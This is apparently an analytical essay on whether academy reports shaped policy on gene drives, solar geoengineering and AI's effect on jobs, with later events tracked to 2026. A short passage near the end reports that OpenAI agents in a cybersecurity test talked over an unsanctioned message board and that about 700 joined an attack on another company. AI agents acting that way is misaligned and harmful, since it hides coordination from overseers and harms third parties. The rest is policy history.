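In *Gene drives in our future* (2018), James Collins, an ecologist who had co-chaired the committee, explained its reasoning at more length. He argued that each proposal needs its own risk assessment because drives work through different mechanisms in very different species. Decisions to use them would also depend on local power relationships, traditions and norms. If an American committee had laid down a universal rule on consent, it would have been deciding for other people, which is more or less what the critics accused it of. Collins also maintained that precaution is compatible with continued research. Elizabeth Heitman, the other co-chair, made the humanitarian case that the chance to reduce human suffering and ecological damage "demands scientific attention" (Offord, *National Academies Recommend Field Trials for Gene Drives*).

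Collins also had a partial answer to Esvelt. By 2018, researchers including Esvelt were designing drives that should fade out or stay in one area. If these drives work in the wild, a field trial becomes much easier to defend.

These answers are reasonable on consent and research, but they do not explain why the committee said so little about commerce. In its final chapter the committee wrote that good governance would have to consider intellectual property and economics, but it did not analyse them. One explanation is that the statement of task mentioned neither. Another is that the academies had divided the subject among several committees. Greely counted three others working around that time, on engineered crops, future biotechnology products and human gene editing, and wondered whether the division made sense.

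Thomas asked whether funding from DARPA and the Gates Foundation contributed to the gaps, which would be a third explanation. Nobody has produced evidence that it did. If the funders influenced the report, they probably did so while NIH and the academies were negotiating the committee's task. The task also explains the vagueness on regulation that Greely disliked, since the committee was told not to draft new rules.

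### What governments and funders did next

Thomas hoped that the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity, the main global treaty on wildlife and ecosystems, would agree a moratorium on releases at their meeting in December 2016. They did not, and campaigners tried again two years later. In November 2018 the Royal Society published a short statement, *Gene drive research: why it matters*, which opposed a moratorium on research, including experimental field trials. The Society timed the statement for the treaty's next conference and addressed the question delegates had to decide there.

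On 29 November 2018 the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity adopted a compromise, calling on governments to take a precautionary approach. Under the decision, governments should consider releasing gene-drive organisms, even for experiments, only after a case-by-case risk assessment and with measures in place to limit harm. Where appropriate, they should also have "sought or obtained" the consent of affected indigenous peoples and local communities.

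Both sides could accept this wording. Legal Planet's *No Restrictive Language on Gene Drives* (2018) presents the decision as unrestrictive. The ETC Group (2018) expected it to slow releases in practice, because official guidance on risk assessment would take years to write. The group was right that the guidance would take years. The parties did not welcome it until 2024, and it is voluntary.

The decision came almost 30 months after the academies' report and resembles it on risk assessment. However, it is a non-binding call to governments, the United States is not a party to the treaty, and the text relies on the treaty's own expert group. It goes further than the American committee by mentioning consent, but the phrase "sought or obtained" seems to let a government ask for consent, be refused and proceed anyway.

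The academies' influence on the World Health Organization is also hard to isolate, because both organisations recommended the same cautious sequence of phases, which the committee had adapted from WHO's 2014 guidance on testing genetically modified mosquitoes. WHO issued a second edition in May 2021 that covered gene drives in more detail.

Funders took up the call to coordinate, though not entirely as the committee intended. Notes from a March 2017 forum (Wellcome, 2017) record plans for joint work on public engagement. A speaker from the Gates Foundation also proposed a coalition to coordinate communications and advocacy in support of gene drives. Such a coalition would start from a settled position, but the committee had described engagement as an exchange that might change a decision.

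The clearest response to the report came from NIH, which had requested it. In 2016 the committee had warned that the local biosafety committees enforcing NIH's recombinant DNA Guidelines might lack the expertise to judge gene drives. In December 2019, NIH's director asked an advisory committee to look into the matter (Bloss and Adelman, 2021, *NExTRAC Gene Drives in Biomedical Research Working Group*). NIH published the resulting *Gene Drives in Biomedical Research Report* in September 2021.

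NIH proposed changes to the Guidelines on 10 August 2023 and published the final version in the Federal Register on 5 April 2024. Since 30 September 2024, laboratories have had to handle gene-drive organisms at biosafety level 2 or higher, the second of four containment levels. Their institutions must appoint a biological safety officer and include someone who understands ecological effects among those reviewing the work. Researchers must also consider whether they might create a gene drive by accident.

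The report-to-rule time was therefore 94 months, or almost 100 counting to the day the rule took effect. NIH did not ask its advisers to start until 42 of those months had passed. The committee reported in record time but waited longer for its first binding rule than the British academies waited for the European cosmetics law. The rule's link to the 2016 report is fairly strong, because three members of the 2016 committee, Collins, Heitman and Jason Delborne, served on the later working group. But the official notice follows the 2021 report and mentions the 2016 one only as a source of further guidance.

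The new rules cover only laboratory research. NIH made no changes concerning field release because, according to its notice, it does not currently support research that involves it. NIH still does not require public engagement, which the 2016 committee strongly emphasized, as a condition of funding for gene drives.

### Decisions in Africa and at the IUCN

African governments will probably make the first real decisions about release. In August 2025 Burkina Faso halted the work of Target Malaria, a research consortium with Gates Foundation money, days after it released genetically modified mosquitoes that did not even contain a gene drive. The government did this even though the consortium had done much of what the American committee recommended. It had approval from the national biosafety agency and had spent years talking to villagers.

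In Tanzania, by contrast, scientists have built a gene-drive mosquito in the laboratory, according to GeneBites. Think Global Health's *As Malaria Spreads, Africa Needs Data on Gene-Edited Mosquitos* argues that African countries need their own evidence to weigh the benefits and risks. SciDev.Net's *Malaria control* (2026), published in November, still treats control over the risks, rules and use of gene drives in Africa as an open question.

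Conservationists are divided too. In October 2025 the members of the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), who include governments and campaign groups, adopted a policy on synthetic biology that favours case-by-case assessment. They narrowly rejected a moratorium on genetically engineering wild species. Neither vote could bind a government, but the close result gives supporters of a moratorium good reason to propose one again.

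### What the committee foresaw

The committee was right to ask about resistance, though it did not predict what would happen. A cell sometimes repairs the cut without copying the drive, which leaves a changed sequence that the drive can no longer target. If the drive harms its carriers, natural selection favours mosquitoes with that change. The committee noted that a target species might evolve resistance, and that one of the 2015 mosquito drives sometimes passed to offspring at only the ordinary rate. Resistance soon appeared in caged mosquitoes. In 2018 researchers at Imperial College London got round it, at least in cages, by targeting a sequence that can hardly change without making mosquitoes infertile. Their caged populations collapsed within about eleven generations.

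Laboratory work on gene drives has moved about as fast as the committee expected, but everything after it has moved more slowly. It expected drives in organisms other than flies and mosquitoes within a few years, and researchers reported a partly successful one in mice in 2019. The committee also feared that people would demand a release in a crisis before anyone understood the ecological effects. Greely thought the Zika epidemic might prompt such demands, but ten years later there has been no such rush. Adalja (2026), in *The Mosquito Man Was Right*, complains that the Pan American Health Organization's new malaria plan doesn't name gene drives.

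The committee did best on gaps in regulation. It saw that American and international rules are based on the assumption that an engineered organism will stay where people put it, which makes no sense for one that is supposed to spread. In its National Academies briefing, it asked whether a mouse with a gene drive would count as an animal drug, a rodenticide or a plant pest, each of which is regulated by a different agency. NIH's later changes supported its concern about local biosafety committees. It said less about conflicts between governments, even though it recognised that a drive would cross borders. A country that refuses a release on its own territory has little protection if its neighbour agrees to one.

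### Whether the wider questions helped

The 2021 NIH report is a useful comparison because three people served on both the group behind it and the 2016 committee. The 2016 committee had a broad task and could not propose specific regulations. NIH asked the later group only whether laboratory guidance was adequate and under what conditions, if any, the agency could support field releases. That group gave far more specific answers, recommending that applicants for field trials be required to submit a plan for keeping the drive local or reversing it, take advice from an independent board, and explain how local people's views would affect the trial's design and the decision to continue. NIH has adopted the laboratory recommendations but has not needed the rest, since it does not fund field trials.

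The later group had five more years of research to draw on, so the difference in advice may not be due only to the difference in task. Still, the comparison supports the critics' view that the task strongly influences the advice. It also suggests that broad and specific tasks are useful at different times. The 2016 committee established that ecology and public consent should be part of the decision, and the later group could then work out what an applicant should have to do about them.

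The wider questions therefore made the report more useful, mainly where the committee said who should do what. It told funders to study ecology and regulators to decide how public views would count. On patents and economics it said only that the subjects were important, which made the report longer but no more useful. The most serious omission was the question of who could refuse a release. The committee could have set out the options, such as a veto for the nearest villages, the national government or every country the drive might reach, without choosing among them or drafting a regulation. Burkina Faso's government decided the matter for itself nine years later.

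## Whether a report can move a contested policy: geoengineering

No country could opt out of a scheme to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, whereas a government that distrusts gene drives can at least refuse to release one on its own territory. Academies in Britain and the United States recommended research into such cooling schemes in 2009, 2015 and 2021. The American government has not set up the research programme its academies designed, and several states have made it illegal to try the technology.

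### Reflecting sunlight and removing carbon dioxide

Geoengineering covers two very different approaches. Carbon dioxide removal takes the main warming gas out of the air, for instance by planting forests or filtering it out and pumping it underground. Solar geoengineering reflects a little more sunlight back into space but leaves the gas in the air.

In the most studied version, aircraft would release sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere, more than 10 kilometres up, where it would form tiny reflective particles. Large volcanic eruptions do the same thing. The National Research Council's *Climate Intervention* (2015) estimates that the 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo put 20 million tons of the gas into the stratosphere and cooled the planet by 0.3°C for three years. Another method, marine cloud brightening, would spray sea salt into low clouds over the ocean to make them more reflective,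 but scientists understand its effects less well.

*Options for the responsible governance of research on solar radiation modification*, a briefing for the European Parliament (Erbach, 2026), gives an estimate of tens of billions of dollars a year for one degree of cooling. That is cheap compared with rebuilding the world's energy system, and the cooling would begin within about a year. The 2015 committee thought one country could carry out solar radiation modification alone. Carbon dioxide removal is slow and expensive and needs the cooperation of the big emitters, but it deals with the cause of the warming.

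Reflecting sunlight would not stop carbon dioxide from making the oceans more acidic. It would also reduce average rainfall, and the Royal Society's *Solar radiation modification* (2025) warns that doing it in only one hemisphere could greatly change rainfall in the tropics. Particles released into the stratosphere to reflect sunlight fall out within one to three years, so somebody would have to keep replacing them, perhaps for a century or longer.

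Stopping the particle injections suddenly would be dangerous. Suppose greenhouse gases would cause 3°C of warming without the particles, and the particles were holding it to 2°C. If the injections stopped, the other degree of warming would arrive within one or two decades, a rate of 0.5 to 1°C per decade. The planet is now warming by about 0.35°C per decade, and many ecosystems already struggle to adapt.

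### Three reports and a repeated request

The Royal Society published *Geoengineering the climate* in September 2009, after twelve academics worked on it for a year. They put emissions cuts first and preferred carbon removal to reflecting sunlight. They also asked British government departments and research councils to spend about £10 million a year for ten years on geoengineering research, and wanted the Society and its partners abroad to write a code of practice for researchers.

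The government's chief scientific adviser, John Beddington, was polite but unenthusiastic. According to a note on the report, also called *Geoengineering the climate*, he said the government would examine it but did not think a major shift in funding was practical.

Academics led from Oxford wrote a set of principles the same year and sent them to a House of Commons committee. One of the academics, Nick Pidgeon, had served on the academies' nanotechnology working group. Under the principles, governments would regulate geoengineering as a public good, involve the public in decisions and have rules in place before anyone used it. Researchers would have to publish their results, and independent experts would assess the effects.

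NASA, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the US Energy Department and US intelligence agencies made the next request and paid for the study, according to Legal Planet's *Climate Engineering* (2015). Marcia McNutt, then editor of *Science*, chaired the committee. It found "vast differences" between removing carbon and reflecting sunlight and published a separate volume on each. It avoided the word "geoengineering" because "engineering" suggested more control than anyone would have.

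The committee opposed using solar geoengineering at a scale that would alter the climate. It recommended an American research programme, without suggesting a budget, and favoured projects, such as cloud studies, that would also improve ordinary climate science. It wanted better satellite instruments, partly so that the United States could detect solar geoengineering by others. It asked only for "a serious deliberative process" about which research needed new rules, and considered recommending a governance structure outside its remit.

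The report also addressed moral hazard, the risk that the prospect of a cheap fix would weaken efforts to cut emissions. The committee argued that the dangers of climate change had become severe enough to outweigh this risk, provided the research was well designed and governed. That judgment is as much about politics as about science, and critics have contested it ever since.

By the third report, the National Academies' *Reflecting Sunlight* (2021), the committee's task included designing a research programme and the rules for it. The academies started the study in late 2018, without a request from any legislator, and published it on 25 March 2021. Their news release, *New Report Says U.S. Should Cautiously Pursue Solar Geoengineering Research* (Lowry, 2021), lists four private foundations, three federal agencies and an academy fund as sponsors.

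The committee proposed spending $100–200 million over five years, plus about 20% more for governance and public engagement. Funders would require researchers to follow a code of conduct. A public registry would list the research, and outdoor experiments would need permits and impact assessments. The committee would allow an outdoor experiment only if it could provide important observations that scientists could not get any other way, and only if it released much less material than accepted sources such as fireworks or commercial aircraft. Regular reviews would include "exit ramps", points at which the programme could end.

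| Year | Research | Rules for research | Use of solar geoengineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | £10 million a year for ten years, including carbon removal | Voluntary code of practice | Only as part of a wider package |
| 2015 | A US programme, with no budget | A discussion of which rules were needed | Not at this time |
| 2021 | $100–200 million over five years | Code of conduct, public registry, permits, regular reviews | No verdict, except that it cannot replace emissions cuts |

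The 2021 American committee repeated much of what the 2015 committee had recommended. Both asked for a national programme coordinated by the U.S. Global Change Research Program. The 2015 committee had called for a discussion of governance, and six years later the second committee found "no coordinated or systematic governance" and described the research as "ad hoc and fragmented". The 2021 committee also proposed a budget and specific rules, which made it much easier to tell afterwards whether anyone had followed its advice.

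### What happened to the American proposals

In *The US National Academies on Solar Geoengineering Research and Governance* (Parson, Corbett and colleagues, 2021), the legal scholar Charles Corbett pointed out that only Congress could create a programme of the recommended size, and suggested starting with a hearing. In June 2023 the White House published a research plan at Congress's request, but no programme followed. The five years covered by the committee's budget ended in March 2026. Erbach's survey of research, published two months later, lists only one set of studies by the American government, NOAA's modelling and laboratory work, which began in 2020. Spending on solar geoengineering research from all sources is less than 0.1% of what the world spends on climate research.

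Members of Congress may be more interested than this suggests. In *Behind closed doors, the politics of solar geoengineering are shifting* (Hiar, 2026), Craig Segall, a former California climate official, says many of them are curious and want to strengthen the government's own expertise. He adds that the interest comes largely from the left.

The committee's recommendation for a code of conduct had the most success. In October 2024 the American Geophysical Union, a scientific society, published an ethical framework for research on climate intervention. Erbach describes it as building on earlier proposals, including the academies'. The framework is voluntary, whereas the committee had wanted funders to enforce a code.

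There is still no comprehensive public registry. An older law already requires Americans to report weather modification to the government, and a voluntary international platform for making research more transparent opened in 2026. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, called for a public registry that same year. The committee had also wanted a UN working group to consider future rules. Switzerland proposed a UN expert group in 2024, but governments could not agree on one.

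The Federation of American Scientists' *Climate Permitting Works* (2026) reported in November that one state, Alaska, was turning away from a ban and towards permits and close oversight. Nobody has shown that the academies' report influenced the change.

### Cancelled experiments and state bans

Public opposition has mattered more than permits in deciding which geoengineering experiments go ahead. In 2012 British researchers cancelled SPICE, a test of a balloon and hose that might one day deliver particles, after a conflict of interest over a patent came to light and some campaigners objected. In March 2024 Harvard researchers gave up SCoPEx, which would have released a few kilograms of particles in the stratosphere. A month later the University of Washington began spraying sea salt particles from a ship in Alameda, California, to test whether they were the right size for brightening clouds,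 and the city stopped the experiment.

None of these tests could have affected the climate. Pinatubo's eruption released billions of times more material than SCoPEx would have. Less publicized experiments often went ahead, including one in 2022 that released 400 grams of sulphur dioxide from a balloon over southeast England. That team seems never to have published its results in a peer-reviewed journal. Researchers who announced their plans and invited comment therefore sometimes fared worse than those who did not, which discourages openness.

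Several American states have gone further. Florida's law prohibits releasing substances into the air to change the weather, the climate or the amount of sunlight. The Federation of American Scientists' *Conspiracy Theories Should Not Dictate Research* (2026) lists bans in Tennessee, Florida and Louisiana, while the Royal Society and Erbach count four. The federation, which opposes the bans, attributes them largely to the belief that aircraft are already secretly spraying the population with "chemtrails". Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the federal health secretary, has publicly supported state bans.

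The movement may be slowing. Legislators in 29 states introduced 70 such bills in the most recent session, and only one passed. But the enacted state bans are the only binding American rules written specifically for solar geoengineering, and they prohibit experiments the academies wanted to allow with a permit. American law has therefore moved away from the academies' advice, and none of the three reports has a report-to-rule time.

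### British money and private companies

Britain did eventually fund the research. In May 2025 the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that backs risky projects, announced £56.8 million for 21 projects on cooling the climate. Another public funder is spending £10.5 million on computer modelling. Together this is about two-thirds of the £100 million the Royal Society had asked for, without allowing for inflation. Most of it came more than fifteen years after the request. In a summary of its *Solar radiation modification* briefing, the Society wrote that this funding had put Britain "at the forefront" of the field.

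This funding is weak evidence that the government acted on the 2009 report. The money covers sunlight reflection, which the Society had liked less than carbon removal. By 2025 the government also had other reasons to act, because the world was close to exceeding 1.5°C of warming, the limit governments had hoped to keep to.

The Royal Society's own advice became more cautious. Its 2025 briefing explains what solar geoengineering might do but makes no concrete policy recommendations (Harvey, 2025, *UK science academy sees promise in solar geoengineering*). Erbach notes that it does not say whether research should continue. The Society had asked for research when there was very little money for it, but took no position once the government was funding it. Perhaps this was tactful, but an opinion would have helped officials decide what to fund next and whether to allow ARIA's planned outdoor experiments.

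Private investors have been quicker. Stardust Solutions, an Israeli-American startup developing its own reflective particles and a system to deliver them, raised $60 million in October 2025. That brought its total to $75 million, nearly as much as ARIA's whole programme. According to Hiar, investors in such companies expect the world to become so hot that governments will pay for the technology. A smaller American company, Make Sunsets, sells "cooling credits" and releases small amounts of sulphur dioxide from balloons. After it launched balloons in Mexico without permission, the Mexican government announced a ban in January 2023.

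### What the committees foresaw

The committees anticipated private actors but did less to prepare for them. In 2015 the National Research Council considered what would happen after an "unsanctioned act" of geoengineering and recommended instruments that could detect a large one. The 2021 committee warned that a research programme might create a community with an interest in using the technology. It also wanted researchers to pledge not to enforce their patents against other researchers. Make Sunsets has since obtained an American patent, and Stardust's particles are proprietary.

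Like the 1976 Guidelines on recombinant DNA, the code of conduct could not bind companies that needed no grants. Permits would have covered companies too, but they depended on governments that showed little interest.

The worst fear about geoengineering is that a rich individual or a small country might take control of the world's climate. The Salata Institute's *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026) reports a researcher's finding that this is unlikely. But Lazard's *Planetary Power* (2026) argues that governments and companies increasingly see geoengineering as a way to gain a strategic advantage, and that the rules have not kept up.

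The committees also predicted public opposition well. The Royal Society wrote in 2009 that acceptance would depend as much on social, legal and political issues as on science. The American committee warned in 2021 that outdoor experiments might well provoke objections, as later happened in Alameda.

Its proposed remedy was less convincing. The 2021 committee cited SCoPEx as an example of public engagement. Within days of the report's publication, the Harvard team postponed a balloon test flight in northern Sweden, where the indigenous Saami people objected to the project. The flight would not have released particles. The Saami Council opposed developing the technology at all, so better consultation about the flight would probably not have changed its position.

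The committees focused mainly on objections about side effects, fairness and emissions cuts. They did not prepare readers for state legislators banning a technology because they thought someone was already using it. A public registry might have reassured some of those legislators, but people who believe in a secret programme are unlikely to trust an official list.

### Whether the reports made the subject respectable

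Supporters can reasonably look for the reports' influence in scientific discussion and research rather than in laws and budgets. Before 2009 many scientists would not discuss solar geoengineering in public. The STEPS Centre, a research group, considered the Royal Society's 2009 report the first major publication on the subject and wrote that it "legitimises further research". Edward Parson, a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, thought the 2021 report arguably the most important contribution since then. No authoritative body had previously proposed so specific a research programme.

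Adrien Abecassis, one of Parson's co-authors, expected the report's effects abroad to be as interesting to watch as its effect on American research. He thought a large American programme would show other governments that the subject was serious and make them less reluctant to study it. He wrote that some European governments were already thinking of asking their own academies for advice.

The European Commission asked for advice on geoengineering in August 2023 and received a scientific opinion in December 2024. The British and French academies published their own reports in October 2025. In October 2026, more than 250 people from six continents attended a conference on climate intervention in Reykjavik. Heatmap News' *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026) describes a field that is "beginning to emerge from the shadows", although people in it still disagree about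 money, governance and whether to use the technology.

The academies probably contributed to this change, which would be a case of conceptual use, but it is hard to say how much. The American programme meant to encourage other countries never existed. The atmospheric chemist and Nobel laureate Paul Crutzen had already brought the idea to wide attention in 2006, three years before the first report. The conference's organiser, Joshua Elliott, cited rising temperatures and Donald Trump's second election as reasons to consider more drastic measures, and he would have had those reasons without any report.

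Respectability has not always helped advocates of research, either. The European Commission's scientific advisers accepted responsible research but recommended a moratorium on using solar geoengineering in the European Union. In April 2026 the EU's member governments also called for a moratorium on its use. The advice may have had some influence, but the EU had already adopted a precautionary position in June 2023, two months before requesting the advice.

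### Whether research leads to use

Hundreds of researchers have signed a call for an international non-use agreement on solar geoengineering, which would end public funding for its development and prohibit outdoor experiments. They think governments could never control the technology fairly, and that studying it does harm by making it seem like a reasonable option. African environment ministers reaffirmed their support for a non-use agreement in July 2025.

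Critics had a more specific complaint about the 2021 report. The committee wanted international cooperation and public involvement from the start, but it had already set out the budget and research topics for an American programme. Only one of its 16 members came from outside North America. Critics argued that giving the public a real say meant consulting it before writing the plan, and that the committee should have made the programme conditional on international rules. This is close to Jasanoff and Hurlbut's objection to the way experts choose the questions. The committee replied, in effect, that waiting for international rules might mean waiting indefinitely, because such agreements usually grow out of national laws. The failure of the Swiss proposal in 2024 suggests this concern was reasonable.

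Critics also worry about what politicians will do with the results. Prakash Kashwan, a political scientist, told Harvey that researchers are "really helpless" to decide how the political system uses their work (*National Academies urge U.S. to study artificial cooling*, 2021). He also wanted the committee to give more weight to the danger of disrupting the monsoon rains that more than 2 billion people depend on.

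The evidence on moral hazard is mixed. Parson and colleagues cite studies in which people who learned about solar geoengineering became more willing to pay for emissions cuts, perhaps because the idea made climate change seem more alarming. In a later experiment with almost 2,300 participants, learning about it made no difference to their behaviour or their stated views on climate policy. Marion Hourdequin, a philosopher on the 2021 committee, thought the question was still open.

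But the public does not set energy policy, and the people with most to gain from delay are not typical survey participants. *Trump ally floats Republican pitch for sun-blocking technologies* (Hiar, 2026) reports a former Trump adviser's argument that supporting geoengineering research might provide a temporary lifeline for fossil fuels. Critics had predicted almost exactly this use. One adviser's argument is not government policy, but it is better evidence of the political danger than a survey can provide.

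The academies' main reply is that research can justify rejecting solar geoengineering as well as using it. Chris Field, the Stanford climate scientist who chaired the 2021 committee, said the programme might show that solar geoengineering "should not be considered further". Parson added that a dozen or more countries could probably already do it badly. If they were desperate enough to try, he argued, it would be better to know the dangers beforehand. A government that wanted to stop another country would also need evidence of the harm.

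Research has led to the rejection of a geoengineering method before. Scientists once hoped to remove carbon dioxide by adding iron to the ocean, which makes plankton grow. By 2015 nearly all studies had concluded that the risks of doing this on a useful scale outweighed the benefits, and the National Research Council left it out of its comparison of the more promising methods. Research on sunlight reflection has also produced arguments for restraint, including the finding that cooling only one hemisphere could shift tropical rainfall.

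In its October 2025 report, the French Academy of Sciences recommended a ban on using solar geoengineering. It also opposed research devoted to it, because such research might make the idea seem normal and discourage emissions cuts. Britain's scientific academy had much the same science to work with that month but declined to say whether further research should go ahead.

The American academies' reply would be stronger if they had explained how a programme would end. The 2021 committee recommended exit ramps but did not specify who could invoke one or what evidence would justify it. It also acknowledged that more research might reveal new uncertainties as well as resolve old ones. Supporters could always cite those uncertainties to justify another five years of funding.

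## Whether a report can keep up with its subject: artificial intelligence

Solar geoengineering changed little between 2015 and 2021, but artificial intelligence changed far more during a single academy study, the one Congress ordered on AI and American jobs. Most of the outside experts who briefed the study's committee spoke before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and the committee published its report almost two years after that release. The study is therefore a hard test of whether academies can advise on a fast-moving technology. It also had a predecessor, published in 2017, so we can compare two sets of academy forecasts with what AI can do in late 2026.

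### How a late report escaped being obsolete

U.S. Congress' *National AI Initiative Act* (2021) became law on 1 January 2021 as part of that year's defence act. Section 5105 gave the National Science Foundation 90 days to hire the academies, and the academies two years from enactment to report to four congressional committees. Blatt (2024) announced the resulting report, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (dated 2025), on 21 November 2024 in *U.S. Should Build Capacity to Rapidly Detect and Respond to AI Developments*. The report came almost 47 months after the Act became law and almost 23 months after the deadline.

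The committee heard its first outside experts on 6 July 2022, three-quarters of the way through the two years. The agenda for its August meeting, in the National Academies' *Committee on Automation and the U.S. Workforce* (2022), still included orientation for members as an objective. By the end of September, nine of the eleven speakers the National Academies list had briefed the committee, including Jack Clark of Anthropic and the economist Daron Acemoglu. The last two spoke on 7 December, a week after ChatGPT appeared. The committee held its only in-person meeting in March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4, a much stronger model.

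If the academies had met their deadline, they would have published the report a month after ChatGPT's release, using text that reviewers had approved before the release. The report would have been out of date within weeks. The delay gave the committee time to rewrite its account around large language models, the systems behind chatbots, which learn from enormous amounts of text to predict the next word. But it also left Congress without the study during the two years when most legislators first had to think about chatbots.

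The rewriting stopped well before publication. The National Academies' chapter on artificial intelligence describes GPT-4 as one of the most capable models "as of July 2023", sixteen months before the report came out. It describes Gemini as still in development, though Google had released it in December 2023. It also mentions that California let Waymo and Cruise run driverless taxis throughout San Francisco from August 2023, but not that the state suspended Cruise's driverless permits that October. Some of the employment figures, however, run into 2024. Three people who had briefed the committee, including Clark, later reviewed the draft, so the academies had reviewers who knew the field.

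The National Academies committee warned in a footnote to its exam results for GPT-4 that readers would "surely encounter more powerful successors to this model".

### Congress asked for recommendations

Section 5105 required the academies to send Congress a report containing "recommendations to address the challenges and opportunities" of AI at work. But the National Academies' statement of task directed the committee to review current knowledge, identify open questions and describe research opportunities and data needs, and ended with the sentence "It will not provide recommendations."

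The statement gives no reason for dropping part of what Congress had ordered. The National Science Foundation and the academies negotiated it, and a research funder has more use for a list of research needs than for advice on labour law. The academies may also have been following precedent, since the 2017 committee had no authority to recommend specific policies either. Whatever the reason, Congress requested the study but did not make the final decision on its questions, so the democratic defence of letting a sponsor shape the task is weak here.

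The committee offered "opportunities" instead. The National Academies' summary lists 28, of which 16 amount to supporting more research. Others are closer to policy, such as certifying the quality of AI tools before publicly funded schools and hospitals adopt them. In its concluding chapter, the committee also suggested exploring a government-chartered non-profit body to combine company and government data on the labour market, which a legislator could turn into a bill. But the committee did not rank its opportunities or estimate their cost, whereas the British nanotechnology working group had named an annual sum that reviewers could later compare with actual spending. The headline on Blatt's news release is worded as what the United States should do, which suggests that the academies' press office also found the distinction awkward.

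The National Academies also acknowledged that AI had "profound implications" for democracy, geopolitics, national security, scientific progress and mental health, but placed all of them outside the report's scope, mainly because Congress had asked only about the workforce. The committee did consider a future in which machines do nearly all the work, and observed that most people would then need income other than wages. It called the resulting problems of ownership and distribution formidable, but set them aside as beyond its scope. That exclusion is harder to defend, because a government would need advice on those problems most if the scenario came true.

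### What the committees said and what happened

The economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell chaired both the National Academies' *Information Technology and the U.S. Workforce* (2017) and its successor. The 2017 report was released on 13 April, according to *New Report Details the Impact of IT on the U.S. Workforce* (2017) by MIT IDE, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Two months later, researchers at Google described the transformer, the design used in nearly all large language models.

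| Statement | Report | Verdict, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Some of the biggest improvements in AI are still to come | 2017 | Borne out |
| Self-driving vehicles will mature and spread within a decade | 2017 | Borne out, but slowly |
| Translating phones and earpieces will be in routine use | 2017 | Borne out |
| Creativity will be a safer skill than routine work | 2017 | Partly overtaken |
| Language models fail to reason correctly from given facts | 2024 | Overtaken |
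| Language models will go on inventing some answers | 2024 | Borne out |
| Significant further advances are highly likely | 2024 | Borne out |
| AI will solve problems before people understand how | 2024 | Borne out |
| AI diagnosis will assist doctors, not replace them | 2024 | Still open |
| AI could double productivity growth within a decade | 2024 | Still open |
| AI is unlikely to outcompete people at nearly everything in the near future | 2024 | Still open |

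The second committee admitted that the 2017 committee "did not grasp the full trajectory" of AI. Language models had arrived faster than expected, and fully autonomous cars more slowly. The 2017 committee expected self-driving vehicles ultimately to reduce the need for taxi drivers and long-haul truckers, and driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several American cities. It was right that computers would get better at extracting information from documents and that this threatened paralegal research, but it greatly underestimated their progress with language. It also advised workers to rely more on creativity, adaptability and social skills, but seven years later the second committee judged many works made with AI to be on a par with human ones.

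#### Reasoning

The 2024 committee listed faulty reasoning among the defects of current systems. This was a fair criticism of GPT-4 in the summer of 2023, and the committee also printed examples of the model reasoning well. But in September 2024, two months before the report came out, OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to work through a problem at length before answering.

The finding is now plainly wrong about the best models. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra and colleagues, October 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, a typical one of which would take a world expert up to about a day. The model got 49 final answers right, and several answers first marked wrong exposed errors in the human solutions. An official who relied on the academies' summary in 2026 would badly underestimate what these systems can do.

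The related finding, that language models produce made-up information, has remained more accurate. The committee expected such errors to become less common but not disappear. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (NPR, November 2026) reported a test of seven chatbots in which 14% of the answers given in October about voting logistics were wrong or outdated.

#### Continued progress

The committee deserves little credit for predicting further advances, because hardly anyone doubted them in 2024. It also said that experts disagreed about the details and timing and that policymakers should allow "wide error bands". That was sensible, but it is hard to imagine an outcome that would have proved it wrong.

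Some of its more specific remarks were better. In its conclusion, the National Academies picked out programming environments that let users build "collaborative communities of agents", in which several copies of a language model take different roles in a long piece of work. In September 2026, about 10,000 AI agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours, as Live Science (September 2026) reported in *Why would you ruin your career?*

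In the past, people had to understand a task before they could automate it. The committee's best prediction, in its chapter on the workforce, was that AI would increasingly reverse this order by solving problems that nobody understood and leaving people to work out how. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Fortnow, October 2026) describes an example. OpenAI's AI refuted a widely used assumption about how hard certain logic problems are for computers, and researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

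The committee's report was about jobs, and it also mentioned, only in passing, that people would find it difficult to supervise such systems and prevent dangerous decisions. METR (August 2026), which evaluates AI systems, later described an example in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. OpenAI agents on a cybersecurity test communicated through an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them joined an attack on another company.

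#### Jobs and productivity

The committee had good reason to distrust dramatic forecasts about employment. A much-cited 2017 study by Frey and Osborne estimated that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of automation. It put the chance of automation at 97% or more each for accounting, bookkeeping, payroll and tax preparation, but employment in that group of occupations grew by 19% over the next seven years.

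The committee therefore described three scenarios for the next 5 to 15 years without choosing among them. In one, AI takes over more middle-skilled work and makes top experts even more valuable. In another, AI gives less specialised workers the guidance to do expert tasks, as when a nurse handles diagnoses that once needed a doctor. In the third, AI outcompetes people in essentially every field and the value of human labour falls to almost nothing. The committee thought this third scenario unlikely in the near future but did not say how many years that meant. If the scenarios could begin to apply five years after publication, it would be fair to judge them in about 2029 at the earliest.

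The committee's first reason for doubt was that many physical tasks, such as plumbing or helping an elderly person bathe, would stay beyond affordable robots for years. This is still the strongest argument, since AI's largest gains have come in work that people do on computers. The committee also expected ageing populations to keep labour scarce, which can hold unemployment down but doesn't affect whether a machine does the work better. Finally, it expected new kinds of work to appear, as they had after earlier changes in technology. New work would protect people only if they could do it better or more cheaply than AI, and the scenario assumes they could not.

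AI's ability to do work is now easier to measure. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that its agents in October completed 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, double the share in March. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gave a 35–65% chance in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. If that forecast is close to right, the committee's "unlikely" will look like a serious misjudgment. But the committee also urged governments to plan for AI that could do most of the work people now do, even though such cases seemed improbable.

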